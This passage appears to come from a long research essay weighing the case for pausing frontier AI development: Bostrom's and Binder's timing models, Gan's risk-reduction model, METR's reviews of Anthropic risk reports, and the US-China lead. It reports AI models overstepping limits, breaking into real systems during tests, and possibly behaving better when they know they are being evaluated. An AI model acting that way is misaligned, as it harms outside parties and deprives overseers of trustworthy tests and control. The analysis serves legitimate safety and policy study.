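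The death rate of 2.5 percent a year is a bigger problem. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and die at the same rate at every age, but most of those deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, about a third of the model's rate. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive would age in the meantime. The model therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay, even for someone who accepts its ethics.

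### Fast to AGI, then a pause

In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it at scale. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, research then reduces risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next twelve months. The rate falls to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and to 2 percent a year after that.

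On these assumptions, the risk falls by 48 percent in the first 16 months. It then falls by 5 percent a year, so the following five years remove only 23 percent of what is left. The best pause is therefore often 16 months or less.

Suppose AGI is five years away and research makes 5 percent progress a year until then. The best pause is nine months if the risk starts at 20 percent, 16 months if it starts at 50 percent, and 2.2 years if it starts at 80 percent. If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan for a starting risk of 20 percent would be to build it immediately and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The AI Futures Project also prefers a late delay, but it does not want to hurry beforehand.

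The rates of progress are guesses about research on systems that do not exist yet. The model also puts all the danger from misalignment at the moment of launch, so studying AGI in a laboratory carries no risk in the model. But the AI models that broke into Hugging Face were in a sandboxed test at the time. The model also has no rivals, whereas a real leader that pauses alone at this stage falls behind if the pause outlasts its lead.

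Bostrom considers that systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading bioweapons or provoking a war. If the death rate doubled once AGI existed, the nine-month pause would shrink to less than four months. If medical progress stopped people from aging before the launch, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 percent would grow from 16 months to 6.3 years.

One reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such medical progress is without superintelligence, even though that progress would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom agreed in the comments that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress had been slow so far.

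### How a pause can backfire

These calculations assume that somebody can choose the best date and keep to it. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several match the fears of Belrose and Barnett: work moves to less careful developers, enforcement leads toward totalitarian rule, a brief pause becomes permanent, or a compute overhang builds up. Others are new:

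- The pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people are less willing to pause later, when it would help.
- Badly designed rules produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work.
- An exemption for national security pushes AI development into the military.
- Governments ignore the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave the warnings lose credibility.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies the race.
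- The pause causes a recession, and people start to see the world as a fight over limited resources.
- The world stays exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.
- Some campaigners become violent, or AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. He adds that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research. One reader answered that a pause in 2023 might have come too early but one in 2026 probably would not.

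The dangers also depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it requires no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to last too long. A strictly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, since nobody could continue the work.

### Counting people not yet born

Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that has nearly the same structure, but Binder asks when to launch superintelligence if the only goal is for humanity to survive and flourish. In the model, humanity faces a yearly risk λ of extinction from other causes until the launch. An aligned superintelligence would eliminate that risk, while a misaligned one would cause human extinction.

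The chance of success is the chance that humanity survives until the launch multiplied by the chance, 1 − p, that the launch goes well. Waiting lowers the survival chance at the rate λ and raises 1 − p by g × p a year. The product therefore keeps growing as long as

g × p > λ × (1 − p)

This is Bostrom's condition with the risk of extinction in place of the individual death rate, apart from the small credit for a year of ordinary life. If λ is 0.1 percent a year and research removes 10 percent of the remaining AI risk each year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

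Binder's result depends on λ, which nobody knows well. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, a forum post, points out that delay also exposes humanity for longer to other dangers, such as advanced synthetic biology. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is large compared with the others. If λ were 1 percent a year, the best time to launch would be when the AI risk was about 9 percent. Binder notes that a government mainly concerned with its own survival might use a higher λ than is right for humanity, and so launch too soon.

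People who count all future generations can accept far longer delays. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. A one-year delay to superintelligence would lose 62 million lives, so by that estimate it would be worthwhile for that reduction alone. If each of the 62 million would have lived 1,400 years, the delay would need to reduce the risk by perhaps twenty times as much, which is still a tiny reduction.

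Even modest concern for future generations can delay the launch by years. The reader who found the error in the table also calculated what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

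Bostrom's analysis covers only the interests of people now alive, but he does not claim that only they matter. He told his critics that he had isolated this one element of a more complicated ethical view to see what followed from it. He had planned to analyze the interests of future generations too, but set that work aside and says it may never get done.

### Who dies and who decides

Another objection starts from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. The now-or-never rule accepts a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, so on this reading it also accepts killing 97 percent of people for certain to let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The reader who raised this objection thought almost everyone would find such a bargain horrible. Gambling with everyone's life is even worse if future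 generations matter at all, because 3 percent of humanity could at least rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the rule only identifies when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. His later models account for other considerations, such as people valuing extra years less when they already have many. He also thought there might be a moral difference between actively killing people and allowing technology to advance.

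The reply addresses the 97 percent figure, but the objection also applies to smaller ones. In the model that includes diminishing value, with a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent progress a year, the best time to launch is still when the risk is about 21 percent. Under the same reading, launching then means killing about a fifth of humanity to benefit the rest.

Other critics think the paper misdescribes what living people want. Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that counting years of life misses people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favors a later launch, but concern for aging parents favors an earlier one. He agreed that the wish for the world to continue mattered and said it belonged in the analysis he had postponed.

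Häggström accepts that an aligned superintelligence could probably extend life enormously. He objects that Bostrom can disown the paper's conclusions by pointing to its narrow assumptions, while powerful people use it to justify racing ahead. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

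Bostrom acknowledges in the paper that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. But he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that the analogy holds only if future people don't count, so Häggström's worry is reasonable.

Bostrom had told Kulveit that the patient makes the final choice about an operation, but that someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it. That justifies doing the calculation but does not answer the point about consent, because nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone the way a patient can refuse surgery.

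### What a year of delay costs

On the scale of the earlier sum, the loss from a year's delay, d, for someone who counts only people now alive is roughly the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance that AI goes well, minus the small value of a year of ordinary life. In the main example with m = 20 percent, that chance is 0.85, so d is about 0.02 at a death rate of 2.5 percent and about 0.006 at today's actual rate of 0.8 percent.

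The table gives the break-even q for a one-year pause under different views of what counts, with the other inputs unchanged. "Never" means the pause does harm even with no rival.

| What counts | m = 5% | m = 20% | m = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at a death rate of 2.5% | never | 6% | 30% |
| People now alive, at a death rate of 0.8% | never | 9% | 32% |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 0.8% | 10% | 33% |
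| Future generations so numerous that d is close to 0 | 1% | 10% | 33% |

The ethical disagreement matters most to people who think misalignment is unlikely. At m = 5 percent, the net gain from a pause is only half a percentage point, so even today's death rate cancels it. At m = 60 percent, the choice of ethical view barely changes the answer.

A longer delay also means more lives lost. In the main example, a delay of about two and a half years would cancel the whole gain at Bostrom's death rate, and it would take roughly eight years at today's rate, unless the longer pause also removes more risk.

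If only people alive today count, who wins can also matter less. Someone who cares only about length of life loses little when a rival builds superintelligence first, if that superintelligence would cure aging for everyone. In that case a, the share of value lost if the rival wins, is small. With a = 0.1 instead of 0.5, m = 20 percent and a death rate of 2.5 percent, the break-even q is about 13 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main example, where delay itself caused no loss.

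## How much misalignment risk a pause removes

In the sum above, the benefit of a pause is mr, where m is the chance of a misalignment catastrophe without a pause and r is the share of that chance the pause removes. r matters as much as m, though most public argument is about m. Someone who puts m at 60 percent and r at 5 percent should expect a pause to lower the risk by 3 percentage points, which is less than the 5 points that someone who puts m at 10 percent and r at 50 percent should expect.

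### Estimates of the risk

In the AI Futures Project's example, the risk of AI takeover is 75 percent if companies develop AI at full speed. Gan cites two lower estimates. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave 25 percent in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. In surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. Some heads of leading AI companies have guessed 10 to 25 percent, though Amodei now says the right choices can make the risk very small.

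Many people close to frontier AI work put no number on the risk. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked at universities or were current or former employees of frontier labs. Most saw serious risks in AI that automates AI research, and the worry in 18 interviews was that it would amplify every other danger from AI. Some doubted that technical limits would allow explosive growth. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton wrote that "humanity may not survive this transition" but gave no probability.

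The published numbers are hard to compare because they cover different periods and conditions. The 75 percent covers about 18 months of very fast progress, while Samotsvety's 25 percent covers the rest of the century. The 75 percent is also conditional on nobody slowing down, and most forecasts aren't. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 40 percent at full speed and 10 percent after a long slowdown, and considers the two scenarios equally likely. Their forecast will be 25 percent, although their m is 40 percent.

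### What METR found at Anthropic

The closest thing to an inspection is a set of reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic raised the rating to low for the models it had in July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on a chain of judgments stated in words, including that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely."

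*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

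If models are safe mainly because they are weak, we can rely on that safety only until they get stronger. The finding therefore provides little evidence about m, which depends mostly on models that don't exist yet. It provides more evidence about state hazard, the danger of keeping today's models around for another month. If that danger is low, waiting now adds little risk.

Anthropic's alignment tests may be less informative than they look, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. This was METR's main disagreement with the company's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which it reviewed in March 2026 (METR, 2026). Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its August report.

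Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives broader reasons why nobody can yet measure the risk. Researchers have no settled way to find out whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks nobody can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because self-improvement might suddenly produce far stronger systems. No misalignment catastrophe has ever happened, so every value of m is somebody's judgment rather than an estimate from counted failures, like the failure rate of jet engines.

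### How research time lowers the risk

Nobody has measured r either, but Gan's paper on risk ceilings shows what it depends on. Gan models a single lab over the same period as the AI Futures Project's example, starting when AI fully automates software engineering.

The lab's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab puts half of it into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the other 45 percent to serve customers. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of that research. By the end of 18 months, computing power has grown eightfold and the lab's own models speed up capability research tenfold, so that research is about 28 times as fast as at the start (√8 × 10). The lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

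Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against the dangers of every later model:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

Knowledge therefore reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion. Each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in S halves the hazard. When 5 percent of computing power goes to safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a month of research cuts all future hazard by 8.3 percent.

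Extra computing power has diminishing returns. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, it learns only 2.74 times as fast.

The figure of 0.086 comes from a judgment. The AI Futures Project guessed that good regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power standing still, and works out how productive safety research must be to give 40 percent:

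- At full speed the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent risk.
- Twelve months of research add 1.03 to S, which multiplies the later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36, and leaves 0.49.
- The year of waiting adds 0.02, for a total of 0.51, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

The model's inputs include a guess that a year's pause removes almost half of the risk, so its results are not evidence for that figure. They can show what else follows if the guess is right, and what happens if it is too optimistic.

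As a result, r depends on m. The pause in this example cuts the cumulative hazard by 63 percent. The table applies the same cut to other starting risks.

| Risk at full speed (m) | Risk after the pause | Share removed (r) | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.63 | 3 |
| 20% | 8% | 0.61 | 12 |
| 60% | 29% | 0.52 | 31 |
| 75% | 40% | 0.47 | 35 |
| 95% | 67% | 0.30 | 28 |

At m = 95 percent, the hazard is so high that removing 63 percent of it still leaves catastrophe more likely than not. So even if a pessimist and an optimist agree on how productive safety research is, the pessimist should use a lower r.

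Others expect a one-year delay to help much less. In 2022, *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* estimated the benefit of delaying superintelligence by a year at about 1 percent. Even if that means a full percentage point, r is only 0.05 when m is 20 percent. The compute overhang in the main example would cancel the whole gain.

### Learning first

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the combined monthly hazard from three companies at 4.9 percent and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The delay is limited because a longer one might let a rival take the lead.

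Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model is about 57 times the cap, so bringing it under the cap takes 5.8 halvings. If research is as productive as the fitted value and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 it may add. If research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as the fitted value, the lab runs out of time and cannot keep both promises under any rule.

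That limit is generous, since a lab that puts everything into safety research for 30 months never develops the final model. Gan therefore also tests a policy that a lab could carry out, in which it stops improving capabilities for 12 months and puts all its computing power into safety research. The lab then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the schedule needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest goes to safety research.

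This policy meets both guarantees if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that limit and 2 percent at the fitted value. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan cannot determine whether another policy would meet both guarantees.

The 75 percent risk at full speed assumes the fitted productivity, so it is not directly comparable with the 8 percent. If research protects less, full-speed development is more dangerous too, and with half the fitted productivity its risk is about 94 percent.

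Under this policy, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of the lab's services over five years. If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as the fitted value, a milder version would be enough. The lab would learn for 7.5 months, then serve customers while it repeated its schedule. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value, and the remaining risk would be 8 percent. In both versions, the lab's computing power keeps doubling every six months even while it has no customers to help pay for chips, which is probably too optimistic for a real company.

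Gan gets the same thresholds, 0.57 and 0.69, when the risk at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75 percent, as long as the cap is tightened to match.

### When slowing down adds danger

If safety research achieves nothing, a slowdown can make a catastrophe more likely. Gan takes this reasoning from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), a working paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The paper distinguishes risk that builds up with time from risk that does so with progress.

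Suppose a lab moving at full speed spends three months at some level of capability. The state hazard there is 0.02 a month, and the step to the next level carries a hazard of 0.20, so this stretch adds 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26 to the cumulative hazard. At half speed, the lab spends six months with the same dangerous model before taking the same step, which adds 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the extra three months produce enough safety knowledge to offset the additional 0.06.

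Gan applies this to several rules proposed for American companies. The table shows how three of them change the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, assuming a 75 percent risk at full speed. Each rule delays development by up to a year.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to the fitted value | Compute floors | Lag on research models | 12-month pause with safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
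| 0 | +5.4 | +16.8 | −4.9 |
| 0.25 | −15.3 | +12.1 | −20.8 |
| 0.5 | −34.7 | +6.4 | −35.0 |
| 1 | −58.6 | −6.8 | −54.8 |

The compute floors, which here leave 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research, add danger only if safety research is close to worthless. The lag, which makes the lab do its research with models from 21 months earlier, still adds danger when research is half as productive as the fitted value. It slows the lab most near the end, when its models are most dangerous, and it moves no computing power into safety research. (The pause helps slightly even in the top row because computing power keeps growing during it, so the lab later passes through the dangerous levels faster.)

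The lag looks better if the final AI model stays dangerous after the period ends. In one version of the risk model that includes this later danger, the lag lowers the risk by 30 points at the fitted productivity, because safety knowledge from the extra months also protects people afterward.

The top row also assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed, but developers in a hurry may test less. If halving the speed also halved the danger of the step in the small example, then even with no safety research the slower lab would add only 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, less than the 0.26 at full speed.

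### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Belrose predicted in 2023 that safety research would stall without new models, which would put r near zero. Amodei also thinks researchers could learn little from the models of that time, but he thinks today's models give them plenty to study.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organizations.

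Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

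People still disagree about what such cases mean. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained about a letter in which the company told Congress that the configuration error, rather than misaligned goals, best explained the incidents. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Researchers can study what such cases mean using existing models, which remain in use during a pause. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their training to improve safety, so the companies also seem to think there is useful work to do now.

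But lessons from today's models may not hold for stronger ones. Anthropic's August report warns that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose the lab pauses for 12 months at the start, moves its computing for capability research into safety research, and then follows its original schedule. If all the knowledge carries over to later models, the pause lowers the risk by 60 percentage points, from 75 to 15 percent. If half of it is lost by the end of the period, the pause lowers the risk by 44 points, still a large benefit. But learning first would then keep both promises only if research were at least 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value, instead of 0.69 times.

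The need for stronger models is therefore a better argument against a long pause than against a short one. Researchers have enough unexplained behavior in current models to study for months. After several years, they might have learned most of what they can about future models by studying the current ones.

### When to pause

Pausing early is cheap because the models are less dangerous. Pausing late may teach more because the models are closer to the ones that matter. In Gan's model, if the lab follows the same path after the pause as it would have without one, the value of adding one month is

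(knowledge gained in the month × cumulative hazard still ahead) − state hazard of the current model

At the start, this value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As development continues, there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce, and keeping the current model becomes more dangerous. The value reaches zero at month 15.9 of 18. After that, waiting adds more danger than the research removes, unless the lab also shifts more computing power to safety.

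This calculation assumes that research is equally productive throughout. The next table relaxes that assumption for the same 12-month pause.

| Productivity of research by the end | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to start | Points removed if the lab starts at once | Points removed at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
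| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make research much more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then it gains about 3 points. If the whole period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best start in the last row moves to month 26 and waiting gains about 6 points.

These results count against the AI Futures Project's preference for saving most of the delay until late, and against Bostrom's advice to hurry toward AGI and then pause. In Gan's model, unlike Bostrom's, holding a powerful system during a pause is dangerous, which eventually makes a late pause harmful. But Gan's model starts only when AI can fully automate software engineering, so the results do not show that pausing well before then would be better still. Amodei's view of 2023 suggests that a pause can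 come too early.

A lab planning a late pause also has to know how far along it is. In Gan's model, the hazard at full speed rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2, and most of the danger comes in the last three months. A lab that misjudges its position by a few months could pause too late to help.

Such a mistake is easy to imagine. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. In the last row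 of the table, a lab that pauses nine months too early gives up about 3 points of risk reduction. If it waits too long, it can lose nearly all of the benefit.

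## How likely delay is to change who leads, and how much that matters

Judging a pause means weighing the gain from safety research against q, the added chance of losing the lead, multiplied by the harm that a change of leader would do. Both q and that harm depend first on the size of the lead.

### The lead over China

The usual way to measure the lead is to take a new Chinese model, find the older American model it matches, and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, including those reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes similar results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

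| Measured by | What the comparison covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI, quoted by Clark | Leading open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
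| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The open-weight rows are not limited to China, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese.

Some observers concluded that the US had lost its lead when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one test of web coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

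Harder tests showed a wider gap. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated corporate network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz puts the model at least four months behind overall, and guesses six.

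The gap in hacking may have narrowed since. In November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. The report cites an American AI company, which found in September that the newest model from Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, could build complete exploits about as well as an American model. Five months earlier, the American model's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The finding comes from a competitor, and the committees want tougher action against Chinese AI, but five months is within the range of the other measurements. However, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine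 months behind.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported the Stanford figure of 2.7 percent in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. When models score close to 100 percent on a test, small differences in score can hide large differences in ability. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored 95 percent or more on competition mathematics. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and the American model Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

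A month of lead also represents a larger difference in capability than it used to, which Mowshowitz describes by saying the months are "denser now." On Epoch AI's index, leading Chinese models scored about 145 at the end of 2025, 9 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154. In 2026 the gap between the best open-weight and closed models has averaged 8 points. The difference in capability has hardly changed, and the lag in months has shrunk mainly because the frontier is moving faster.

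All of these comparisons use released models. OpenAI had a stronger unreleased system in July, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the real American lead may be somewhat longer. The evidence fits the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months, and the lead in hacking is more likely to be near the lower end.

The American lead in computing power is much larger. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, and expected little change through 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned $53 billion over three years (Chan (2026)).

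But the American chips are spread across many companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's supply, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China pooled two-thirds of its chips in one national project, that project would have 10 percent, not far behind Google.

### Why six months of lead can last twelve

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan derives how long the follower needs to draw level once the leader stops.

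The follower closes the gap in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount each month, a. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is therefore

a + δG

Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at this speed. Only the δG part changes, so the speed itself falls at a rate of δ a month, and after t months it is the starting speed times e^(−δt). The follower draws level when G reaches zero, which leaves a speed of just a. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, the catch-up time T satisfies

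(a + δG₀) × e^(−δT) = a

Dividing by a and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

If progress is measured in months of the leader's normal work, a follower that is six months behind and has been keeping pace has a G₀ of 6 and a starting speed of 1. If diffusion supplies 80 percent of that speed, a is 0.2, δ is 0.8/6 (about 0.133) and u is 4. The follower then catches up in ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months.

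| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left (months of progress) | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes two-thirds of the gap in the first six months but needs another six to close the rest, because it has less and less left to copy.

The formula also applies to a leader that slows down without stopping. If the leader moves at speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. At half speed that is 0.3/0.133, or about 2.3 months of progress, so the leader stays ahead indefinitely. But if it later stopped completely, the follower would catch up in about 7 months instead of 12. In the simpler model used earlier for Amodei's position, the same half-speed leader lost its lead after two years, because how much the follower learned depended on the leader's current speed rather than on the remaining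 gap. Nobody has measured which assumption is more accurate.

The twelve-month catch-up time is also an assumption. The AI Futures Project proposed both that figure and the raw lead, and Gan worked backward to find how much diffusion they imply. For the follower to catch up in twelve months, diffusion has to supply 58 percent of the follower's progress if the raw lead is eight months, and 94 percent if it is four months.

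### If China relies on its own research

A follower that does more of its own research catches up sooner. The next table comes from Gan's full model, in which computing power grows and better AI speeds up research. The follower always starts six months behind.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Speed of its own research, relative to the leader's at the same capability and date | Catch-up time |
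|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

The last follower needs less than six months because chips have become more plentiful since the leader did the same work.

The House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, which suggests that a lot of capability spreads from American to Chinese labs. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say this is not the only explanation for China's progress.

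Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and points to original Chinese work on making models cheaper to run. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the computing and memory a model needs to process text, and other Chinese labs have adopted it. Distillation is only one form of diffusion. The AI Futures Project notes that companies also learn from each other's papers and by hiring each other's researchers.

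Gan's main example assumes the follower does its own research as if it had only 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. Chip distribution offers a rough check on that figure. The AI Futures Project estimates that China as a whole had about a fifth as much computing power as the United States, and that DeepSeek had about a fifteenth as much as Google. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so these followers would work at about 0.45 and 0.26 times the leader's speed. According to the table, catch-up would then take roughly seven to nine months.

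That estimate uses old chip counts and assumes that both countries use their chips equally well. Still, it suggests the twelve-month figure is generous. If the gap is now six months, the United States would probably keep its lead through a six-month pause but might lose it during a year-long one. If a finished model were stolen, either pause would be long enough to lose the lead.

### A company that stops alone

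The gaps between American companies are smaller. Epoch AI's index gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 150, with overlapping margins of error. All three came out within about three weeks in late 2025. At the 2026 rate of 8 points in four months, the four-point gap between first and third equals about two months of progress. The order also depends on the task. In CAISI's July tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits but slightly behind it on a set of hacking puzzles.

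Domestic rivals also have plenty of chips, so they depend less on diffusion. In Gan's model, a rival two months behind with equal computing power and no diffusion would catch a leader that had paused in about 1.8 months. A company that pauses alone for three or four months should therefore expect to lose its lead.

The harm from losing the lead to an American rival depends almost entirely on how cautious that rival is, since its lead would not put an authoritarian government ahead. In the main example with m at 20 percent, a stop that hands the lead to an equally careful domestic rival is still worthwhile, as calculated earlier. If the rival is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, the break-even q falls to 20 percent, and a stop of several months would probably push q above that.

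It isn't clear which American companies are less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back training this year, and Musk of SpaceXAI has endorsed slower development. The effect on the United States' lead over China is easier to judge. If the leading American company stops and the next one is two months behind, the country loses at most about two months of that lead.

### When the follower keeps racing

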